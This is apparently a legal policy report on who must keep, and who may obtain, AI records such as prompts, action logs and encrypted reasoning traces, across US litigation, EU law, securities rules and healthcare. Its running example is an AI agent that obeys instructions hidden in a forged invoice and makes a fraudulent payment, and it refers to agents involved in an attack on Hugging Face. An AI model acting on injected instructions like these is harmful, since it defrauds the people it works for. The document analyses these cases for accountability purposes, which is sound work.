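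The DOJ memo states that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Poor records don't prove a crime, because under most statutes a finding that a company's controls were deficient does not establish the mental state that an offence requires. The memo adds that unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability. However, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation has been a crime since long before the memo.

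Yet the memo may change more companies' habits than SB 53 will. It supplements the guidance prosecutors use to judge corporate compliance programmes, and these judgements influence whether they charge a company and on what terms they settle. Prosecutors may also give credit to a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if it detected the problem in time for the company to fix and report it. A company can't easily claim this credit without records, so its lawyers now have a reason to ask why it chose zero retention and to write down the answer.

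A hospital or bank may have a good reason for choosing zero retention, which reduces the number of places where confidential data can leak. The thefts from model hosts that Dragos uncovered show that the danger is real. Robinson says to watch how retention choices made for privacy laws are treated. As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep the record under its own access controls while the provider keeps nothing. Prosecutors could hardly object that the record wasn't kept, but they would have to trust a record stored by the company under investigation.

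### When the government uses the AI

Federal agencies also deploy AI systems, and their record-keeping duties predate language models. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business, if the agency has preserved it or should preserve it as evidence of its decisions, policies or other activities. Agencies can destroy these records only under a retention schedule approved by the National Archives, so the retention period depends on the type of record.

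An employee's prompt is recorded information, but much of what employees type into a chatbot is not worth preserving. Under the statutory test, a request to fix the grammar of an email probably leaves no record that anyone must keep. But if an official asks a model which of two hundred grant applications to reject and follows its advice, the prompt and the answer are evidence of how the agency made a decision. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

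The reasoning trace is a harder case because an agency probably has not "received" a trace that stayed with the provider or arrived encrypted. The agency could also say truthfully that the trace played no part in the official's decision. That second argument would be much weaker if an AI agent made the decision without an official, because the trace might be the only account of the agency's reasons. An agency could avoid the problem by requiring readable traces in its contract with the provider.

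The public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, though exemptions protect some internal deliberations and trade secrets, among other things. The Act gives outsiders a way to request a government AI agent's record, but not a private company's.

The table sets out the duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Source of the duty | What the company or agency must do | Who has the duty | Period | Who may demand the record |
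|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Record events automatically and keep the logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, for logs under their control | At least six months; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents; tell authorities before altering the system | Providers of high-risk systems | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days; no retention period; probably no effect before December 2027 | National authorities |
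| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Supply information and access to the model | Providers of general-purpose models | Deadline set in each request; no retention period; applies now | European Commission and, for evaluations, its appointed experts |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Keep model documentation and information on serious incidents | Signatories | Ten years for documentation; at least five for incidents | AI Office |
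| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents; keep unredacted versions of published documents | Frontier developers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; keep for five years | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report safety incidents | Large frontier developers | Report within 72 hours; applies from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces |
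| Justice Department memorandum | No new duty; prosecutors assess whether records permit a reliable account | Companies that develop, deploy or use AI | None set | Federal prosecutors, under their existing powers |
| Federal Records Act | Keep records of public business, including some prompts | Federal agencies | Depends on the approved schedule | National Archives; the public, through freedom-of-information requests |

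## Can a court or an injured person obtain the record?

A US court can order a company to hand over a reasoning trace that still exists, because civil evidence rules cover all kinds of electronic data. But no court appears to have ordered a provider to produce one in a published ruling from 2025 or 2026. Judges have ordered OpenAI to produce more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations, but nearly all came from models that wrote no separate trace.

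The usual way to get evidence from an opponent in a US civil case is discovery, the stage at which each side can require the other to hand over relevant material. Suppose the furniture maker sues its provider in a federal court and claims that the model obeyed instructions hidden in the forged invoice. The furniture maker has two encrypted reasoning blocks, and the provider has the key. (If their contract sends disputes to arbitration, the furniture maker can probably demand less.)

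### When the duty to preserve begins

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be long before anyone sues. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's survey of the cases, finds that courts apply the same test to AI prompts and outputs as to other evidence. Once this duty begins, the company has to suspend routine deletion and tell its staff what to keep, an instruction known as a litigation hold.

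The furniture maker discovers the loss on day 45 and should expect a dispute from then on, so it must keep its blocks, prompts and action log. The provider has no reason to expect a dispute until the furniture maker complains. If the provider deleted its own copy on day 30, it broke no duty and a court can't punish it. The furniture maker's first letter should ask the provider to keep the decryption key and the model version, as well as any stored text. The key contains no information about the payment, but the blocks can't be decrypted without it.

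Holds also fail because of ordinary mistakes. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, told an employee to preserve the logs of an internal AI tool. As Kilpatrick recounts, the employee thought the system kept them for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that telling employees not to delete anything may achieve little if the vendor's settings keep deleting data.

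### Relevance and proportionality

Discovery covers material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The trace behind the disputed payment should easily meet both requirements, since it is two short texts about the decision at issue. It can be relevant even if it doesn't accurately reflect how the system reached that decision, and the provider can argue later that it proves little.

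The furniture maker would have more trouble getting traces from other customers' agents, although these might show whether the provider could have foreseen the failure. A judge would weigh their value against the expense and the other customers' privacy, and might allow only a sample. In September 2025 the court in the Times's case refused to make the newspaper hand over its staff's prompts and outputs. According to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025), the court found them irrelevant to the main copyright issues and also thought reviewing tens of thousands of entries would be disproportionate. The court did not sanction the Times for the logs it had lost, because they were irrelevant too.

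The furniture maker may also have to disclose records of its own investigation. Courts have protected prompts that lawyers wrote to test legal theories. But Kilpatrick reports that music publishers suing Anthropic lost that protection for prompts and outputs from an investigation they ran after filing suit, because they had indicated that witnesses would testify about it. If the furniture maker's lawyers run the agent 100 times on the forged invoice and an expert testifies about the results, the provider will probably get to see the unhelpful runs too.

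### Who controls an encrypted trace?

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce material in its "possession, custody, or control." This can include data on a vendor's servers. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's blog, Subject to Inquiry, a company may control data if it has a legal right or the practical ability to obtain it. Some federal courts, including those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, require a legal right.

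This test fits encrypted reasoning poorly. The furniture maker holds the encrypted blocks but has no contractual right to have them decrypted, and under zero data retention the provider holds only the decryption key.

A judge could solve the problem by having the furniture maker give the provider the blocks and ordering the provider to decrypt them. Rule 34 supports this to some extent, because it covers data that a party can read only "after translation" into a usable form. The provider could reasonably object that it has to translate only its own data, not files an opponent brings to it. It could also object that a party need not create new documents for a lawsuit, but that is less convincing because decryption only recovers text the model has already written. Decryption would take the provider little effort, so a judge who thought the trace mattered would probably order it.

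If the timber supplier sued only the furniture maker, the provider would be an outsider to the case, so the parties would need a subpoena to get the record from it. Courts protect outsiders from undue burden. The federal Stored Communications Act also stops some providers from giving private litigants the contents of communications without the user's consent. How far the Act covers AI providers is unsettled, but the furniture maker could avoid the question by consenting.

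The New York Times and other publishers state in their brief for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI denied having possession, custody or control of the logs from ChatGPT's enterprise version. A litigant who got that answer would have to ask the enterprise customer for the logs.

### Protective orders

A provider would probably object that its traces contain trade secrets. The judge can address this with a protective order, which limits who may read the material and how they may use it. Under the order in the OpenAI litigation, recipients may not disclose the material without permission or use it commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Courts sometimes restrict sensitive technical documents to outside lawyers and independent experts.

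Such an order would largely address the fear of distillation, because a competitor couldn't train a model on the two traces without seeing them. But it might also keep the traces from the furniture maker's own staff, who need to know what went wrong so they can fix the agent.

### Sanctions for lost data

Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved, the loss happened because it failed to take reasonable steps, and other discovery can't restore or replace the evidence. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court may tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

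| Event | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The provider deletes its copy on day 30, before anyone has complained | No sanction, because the duty had not begun |
| The furniture maker discards its blocks on day 50 to save space | Measures to cure the harm, if the provider could have decrypted the blocks |
| The provider destroys the key after receiving the furniture maker's letter | Measures to cure the harm; a presumption against the provider if it meant to keep the text from the court |
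| The provider never stored the trace, under zero data retention | Probably no sanction, because the rule does not require a company to create records |

K&L Gates suggests that courts may be more willing to find harm from the loss of AI records, which can show decision-making that the final documents don't. This applies more strongly to a reasoning trace than to a chat.

A court may also order a company to start keeping data that it would normally discard. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in Los Angeles ordered the operators of TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to preserve server log data that otherwise existed only briefly in the computer's working memory. The court did not punish them for the data they had already lost. A similar order could make a provider save an agent's future traces, but it would not recover the old trace that the furniture maker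 needs.

### The OpenAI copyright litigation

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduces their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say whether it would.

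On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

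The order was unusually broad, covering consumer ChatGPT and API content, but OpenAI told customers at the time that it did not affect those using the API with zero data retention.

The preservation order lasted less than five months. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new data as of September 26, by agreement between the parties. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving data from accounts linked to a list of web domains. The ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

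Meanwhile the parties argued about which logs OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary, deleted and enterprise chats. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and refused on December 2 to reconsider.

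In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that at least 99.99% of the conversations had no particular relevance to the publishers' claims. It also pointed out that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status remains private even after software removes the name. The users were not part of the case and had no chance to object. Techdirt made the same complaint in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025). In a letter, the publishers called the privacy concern a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

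Wang had found that even conversations without any news articles were relevant to OpenAI's defence. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026. According to News Plaintiffs, he reasoned that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring the least burdensome discovery possible.

The privacy objection was serious, because people can sometimes be recognised from their stories alone. But it depends on the users not being parties to the lawsuit. A provider could hardly raise it against the furniture maker, which would be requesting the trace of its own agent's work.

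OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions that it had made with an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. This is a promising sign for anyone who receives encrypted reasoning blocks in discovery, because Wang had ordered the logs so that the publishers could examine them, and she did not accept a version they couldn't examine.

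In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these cases, quotes her finding that OpenAI's designated witness had not been properly prepared for his deposition. Wang put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

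The publishers filed a new motion for sanctions in July. They allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats, let more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample disappear despite the preservation order, and concealed for two years that it could search its logs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). As of November 2, the court had not ruled on the central question of whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to train on the articles, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

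### Did the logs include reasoning traces?

Few of the logs could have included a reasoning trace, because the publishers had asked for a sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only in September 2024. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had collected the 78 million logs by June 2023.

The public documents don't settle whether the sample includes reasoning traces for conversations from its last weeks. Wang's preservation order refers to "output log data" and doesn't mention reasoning. The publishers requested users' queries and the responses to them, and OpenAI described each conversation as a series of prompt-output pairs, which suggests the traces were left out. However, OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, so one of those fields might contain reasoning.

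### Injury suits and California's case

Suits over deaths linked to chatbots have also concerned conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI answered that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The suit concerns GPT-4o, which wrote no separate reasoning trace. A provider that relied on a trace in the same way would find it hard to withhold the rest of the reasoning from the other side.

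Someone who never used the chatbot is in a weaker position. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and that OpenAI refused to give the estate the full conversations. Adams's family, like the unpaid timber supplier, had no account from which to download the record, so it needed a lawsuit to get it.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is more likely to bring reasoning traces into court. The state filed it on November 16, 2026, and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). As of early December, no order to produce traces had been reported.

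OpenAI would have trouble arguing that these traces are too secret to share or too difficult to retrieve, since it has already shown many of them to outside investigators. The state could also ask for evidence that the investigators' terms excluded, such as the agents' messages from May and June, which might bear on whether the harm was foreseeable. The state could get sanctions against OpenAI for wiping the message board on July 6 only if the company should have expected litigation by then.

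### Benavides v. Tesla

A maker may also be wrong about which records it has. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had saved a file of video and other data from the moments before the crash. Within minutes it sent the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The victims' lawyers asked for the data for years, but Tesla said it didn't have it. In 2024 an outside expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, recovered the data from a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, the Washington Post reported in August 2025. He also found signs that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the file on its servers.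 Its lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything.

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

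The plaintiffs could check Tesla's answer because they had the car's computer and an expert could read what remained on it. An expert hired by the furniture maker couldn't do the same with well-encrypted reasoning blocks. But the blocks would prove that the model had written a trace and show roughly how long it was. The provider could still plausibly claim that it could no longer decrypt the trace.

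### The EU Product Liability Directive

Most European legal systems give litigants far less discovery than US courts do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive narrows that gap for people injured by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Older products generally remain under the 1985 directive, unless a substantial modification makes them count as new.

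The furniture maker couldn't use the directive to recover the fraudulent payment. Only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. A furniture worker injured by an AI-controlled saw could claim against its manufacturer, and possibly against the company that supplied the model.

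The worker would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets, and can take measures to keep them confidential during and after the case, such as restricting who reads a document. So a trade secret affects how the defendant discloses the trace, but doesn't automatically excuse it from disclosure.

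The court can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This power is a better basis for demanding a decrypted trace than anything in the US rules, because the directive was written with complex digital evidence in mind. A manufacturer that had the key but handed over only ciphertext would probably not meet the requirement.

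If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption, and the worker must still prove the injury and, normally, that the defect caused it. Unlike the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e), this presumption doesn't require proof that the defendant intended to deprive the other side of evidence.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at its disposal", so a provider that never stored the trace, or deleted it before the accident came to light, can say that it has nothing to disclose. The directive contains no general duty to keep such records. The worker might then rely on another provision, which lets the court presume a defect or its causal role if the worker shows that element is likely and technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The worker could use the missing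 trace to help show the difficulty, but would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

### The right to an explanation

EU data protection law gives people a right to information about some automated decisions, even if they have not been injured. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the assessment, and the company resisted, citing a trade secret.

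The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula alone isn't enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome may be sufficient.

If a company says the information contains a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judgment also rules out national laws that refuse access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

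This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The forged invoice case wouldn't qualify. If the furniture maker used an agent to reject job applicants without human involvement, a rejected applicant could probably rely on the judgment.

The applicant would have a right to an explanation, not necessarily to the trace, and the furniture maker might explain the decision better by rerunning the application with one detail changed at a time. But if the authority wanted to check the explanation against the trace, the furniture maker could submit only encrypted blocks. The furniture maker remains responsible for explaining its decision, so it would need the provider's help or a model whose reasoning it can read.

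### Police warrants

Police investigating the invoice fraud could ask the furniture maker for its files. US police normally need a search warrant to get the content of someone's conversations from a provider, which requires a judge to find probable cause. OpenAI's published policy also requires a warrant or its equivalent for user content. A warrant could cover a stored trace if it described the data broadly enough, but police can't use it to recover a trace that the provider has deleted.

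Under the Stored Communications Act, police, unlike the furniture maker, can require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order. They don't need a judge's permission to do this.

What users tell a chatbot may not be as confidential as what they tell a lawyer, though they sometimes assume it is. Esquire Solutions' *Managing AI Data in Pretrial Discovery* reports that in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a client had waived attorney-client privilege for information he gave to a consumer AI tool. If the furniture maker's clerk asks a chatbot whether he is to blame for the payment, detectives may be able to read the chatbot's answer long before anyone can read the agent's reasoning.

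## How does finance make records readable to its regulators?

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires brokers and dealers to keep specified records for years and give them to regulators in readable form on request. Someone must also promise in writing to produce the records if the firm fails to. A furniture maker, by contrast, may delete most of its internal messages until it expects a dispute. The SEC has not decided whether the rule covers what a broker's employees type into an AI system, let alone the system's reasoning trace.

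### Which records a broker must keep

A companion rule, 17a-3, lists the records a firm must create, such as a memorandum of each customer's order. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep those records and other documents its business generates. The main periods below come from eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online text of the rule.

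| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily record of trades, and ledgers | Six years |
| Memoranda of orders | Three years |
| Communications about the firm's business, including internal ones | Three years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance and supervision manuals, with every revision | Three years after the firm stops using them |
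| Articles of incorporation and minute books | Life of the firm |

The firm must keep the trading records, order memoranda and communications in an easily accessible place for the first two years.

A firm must keep its reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for 18 months, but it may regenerate a report on request instead of storing it. If it has changed its software and can no longer recreate the report in the original format, it must explain the changes. If it can't recreate the report at all, it must hand over the parameters it used. Regeneration works because ordinary software produces the same report from the same data, but rerunning a language model may not reproduce its trace.

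### Storage that a regulator can read

Until 2023, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) added the option of a system that allows changes but keeps a complete audit trail. The system must log every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and it must be able to recreate the original record.

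Under either option, the regulator must also be able to read the records. The rule defines an electronic record-keeping system as one that lets people view and download records. The firm must be able to supply each record in a "human readable format" and in a reasonably usable electronic one, along with any information the regulator needs to find it. It must also have a backup or another way to access the records if the main system fails.

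A file that nobody can open doesn't comply, however carefully the firm stores it. Brokers may encrypt their records, but they must be able to decrypt them on demand. If a broker's only memorandum of an order were inside an encrypted reasoning block of the kind that AI providers return, the broker would be in breach from the first day, even though it had deleted nothing.

### Who promises to open the files

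The rule contains two separate written promises, called undertakings, and they deal with different risks.

In case a firm can't or won't produce its electronic records, a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party signs an undertaking to download them for the regulator in readable form. The signatory must have access to the system, directly or through a specialist. An executive may name up to two deputies and three specialists but remains responsible. Before the 2022 amendments, only a third party could sign. The change made the arrangement cheaper but less independent, since an executive who has helped to hide something is unlikely to be a reliable guarantor.

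The other undertaking applies when an outside company holds the records. That company must tell the SEC in writing that the records belong to the broker, and promise to let officials examine them and to supply complete copies. Cloud companies objected that they could not promise this. SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers and investment banks, said in its comments on the amendments that renting cloud storage is much like keeping files in-house, and that the cloud company generally can't produce a customer's records itself.

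The SEC answered by letting these companies make a weaker promise, to help officials as far as they are able and not obstruct them. But a cloud company may make this promise only if the broker can reach its records without the company's intervention. If the broker "must ask the third party to first decrypt the records", the company has to give the full undertaking. Whoever can open the records must promise to open them, and any third party holding the keys to reasoning traces would have to follow the same principle.

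Rule 17a-4 gives regulators access to a broker's records but gives the broker's customers none, so a customer who has lost money normally needs a lawsuit or an arbitration to see them.

### European rules for trading algorithms

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has applied since January 2018 and sets a similar standard of readability. An accompanying regulation requires firms to store records so that the authorities can readily access them and reconstruct each key stage of a transaction. Corrections must leave the earlier contents visible. MiFID II also requires firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and keep them for five years, or seven if the authority asks. Unlike the American rule, it entitles the client to a copy on request.

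MiFID II has special rules for algorithmic trading, in which software decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. An authority can ask a firm to describe its strategies, the limits it has set for the software, its risk controls and its tests. A high-frequency trader, which sends very large numbers of orders at great speed, must also keep a time-sequenced record of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years. The record identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Under the clock standard issued with MiFID II, such a trader's clocks could differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds, and time stamps had to be recorded to the microsecond. By contrast, the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to estimate when most of the agents' actions happened.

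For each material change to their trading software, firms must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. With the order record and the right version of the program, an engineer can usually work out why a conventional algorithm sold at 10:41, because the rules it followed can be read in the code.

A language model's weights don't reveal its reasons in this way. A firm that put a model in charge of trading could log each order to the microsecond and note every change of version, and its records still might not show why the model made a trade. An AI agent's reason for a trade may be only in its reasoning trace, whereas MiFID II's drafters could assume that the reason would be in somebody's messages or in the code.

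### The penalties for unrecorded messages

The SEC has punished firms for missing records even when it found no other offence. Bankers and brokers were discussing business over WhatsApp and personal text messages, which their employers didn't save. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. On September 27, 2022, the SEC charged 16 Wall Street firms, which together agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. Another 12 firms settled for about $63 million in January 2025. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) puts the total at over 90 cases and more than $2.2 billion in penalties. That total excludes penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which pursued many of the same banks.

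The industry thinks this is a lot of money for a technical offence. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* stresses that the cases did not involve misconduct that harmed investors, and adds that SEC chairman Paul Atkins has called the resources spent on them unjustified for that reason. SIFMA also complains that the SEC gave no credit for good-faith efforts. That is an overstatement. In September 2024 the SEC imposed no penalty on one firm, Qatalyst Partners, because it had reported itself and tried hard to comply.

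The lack of proven harm is partly a result of the violation, which weakens the argument about harm. Nobody can search messages that no longer exist for signs of fraud. In JPMorgan's case, the SEC found that the firm had often failed to search employees' personal devices when it answered requests from other investigations, so the missing records may have affected cases unrelated to record-keeping.

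The penalties changed firms' behaviour, though not always as the SEC would have wanted. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules* summarises a survey in which fear of enforcement had kept 44% of firms from permanently deleting messages that their own policies deemed non-essential. Some firms used as many as 50 vendors to capture email, texts, chat and video.

Enforcement has since become milder, but the duty remains. In February 2026, a federal court in Illinois rejected Arete Wealth Management's attempt to avoid the rule. Arete had argued that the rule's reference to communications about a broker's "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague, and that the rule did not cover some of its staff's text messages.

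### Are prompts and traces records?

No US securities regulator has written a retention rule specifically for AI, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology companies covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel said existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work.

A broker's chatbot answering a customer is one of the easy cases. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that the firm must keep the reply, which may count as correspondence or as a communication with the public, depending on who receives it. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private body that supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight.

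It is harder to say whether firms must keep records of their employees' internal exchanges with AI. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who uses his personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervision procedure and saves none of the exchange. The procedure turns out to be defective, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The officer could argue that he gave a command to a program, much like a search query, and communicated with nobody. FINRA could answer that the exchange looks like a conversation with a colleague, and that without a record of it, staff could conceal how they reached a decision. Diamond and Sheridan think both positions are respectable and advise cautious firms to allow only approved AI tools that save prompts and responses. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) finds that firms are already moving towards treating these exchanges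 as records.

FINRA gives its own advice in *GenAI*, part of the annual oversight report it published in December 2025. It suggests that a firm's monitoring may include storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model the firm used and when. It also suggests that firms may want to consider how to track agents' "actions and decisions". FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning by agents can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, but it doesn't ask firms to keep the reasoning. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists the agents that brokers are beginning to explore, including some that devise strategies and execute trades. He states that the post creates no new duties.

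Bank supervisors focus on models rather than messages. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to document each model well enough for an outsider to understand its operation, assumptions and limits. This documentation explains how a model works in general, but an examiner couldn't use it to find out why the model approved a particular payment.

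Suppose a broker's AI agent sells a customer's shares and emails her about it. The broker must keep the order memorandum and the email, and would be wise to keep the prompt. It could argue that the reasoning trace is not a communication, because the model generated it for internal use and no one sent it to anyone. I think this is the better reading of the rule's current text, even if it defeats much of the rule's purpose.

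A broker that saves readable traces anyway may have to give them to the SEC. Rule 17a-4 lets the SEC ask for any of a broker's records that are subject to examination, not only those the broker had to preserve. A firm that worries about what its AI agents write may therefore prefer a provider that withholds the trace.

### Cost, excess and unread files

Estimates of the recordkeeping burden vary widely. The SEC estimates that about 3,298 active brokers each spend an average of 254 hours a year on Rule 17a-4, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025). Firms in SIFMA's survey reported spending between 2,000 and more than 42,000 staff hours a year on retention, and brokers' storage costs ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million. Both sets of figures could be right, because most brokers are small and a trade association's survey probably draws heavily on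 large ones. SIFMA also has an interest in high numbers because it wants the SEC to relax the rule.

The same survey found that large firms save as many as 28 million messages in a single weekday. Investigators usually search an archive for a few names and dates once they suspect something, so it can be useful even though nobody will ever read most of the messages. But a firm that keeps everything also has to pay to protect everything, and a thief has more to steal. Long traces from thousands of AI agents would add to the records the firm has to protect.

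SIFMA makes a similar complaint about the undertakings by storage companies. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports SIFMA's claims that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" used one to reach a broker's files and that some cloud companies refuse to sign them. The refusals are a practical problem, but the lack of use is weaker evidence against the undertakings, since a broker that knows the SEC can go to its storage company has little to gain by refusing to cooperate.

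SIFMA wants the SEC to limit the record-keeping duty to business messages with customers and to exclude everything people put into or get out of AI tools, because it says these exchanges don't take place between natural persons. The exclusion would spare firms from archiving every request to tidy up a paragraph. But it would also exempt the records of an agent that manages a customer's trades, even though the agent may be doing work that a human broker used to discuss in messages the rule covers. Excluding only trivial uses would address most of the complaint about volume and still keep the records of agents that trade.

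The SEC may settle part of this. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the words "business as such". Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December.

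## How does healthcare divide access among patients, courts and reviewers?

A US hospital keeps several records of the same event, and the law lets different people see each one. Patients can demand a copy of their medical record. If they sue, they can usually also get the audit trail, a log of who opened or changed that record. They normally can't see the hospital's internal safety analysis, even if they sue.

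Suppose a worker at the furniture maker cuts his hand and tells the hospital doctor that he is allergic to penicillin. An AI scribe, which records the conversation and drafts the doctor's note, leaves out the allergy. The doctor signs the note, a nurse gives the man penicillin, and he nearly dies.

| Record | What it would contain | Can he get it by asking? | Can he get it in a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
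| Medical record | The drug, the dose and the reaction, but no allergy | Yes | Yes |
| Audit trail | Who opened, wrote or signed each entry, and when | Unsettled | Usually, if it is relevant |
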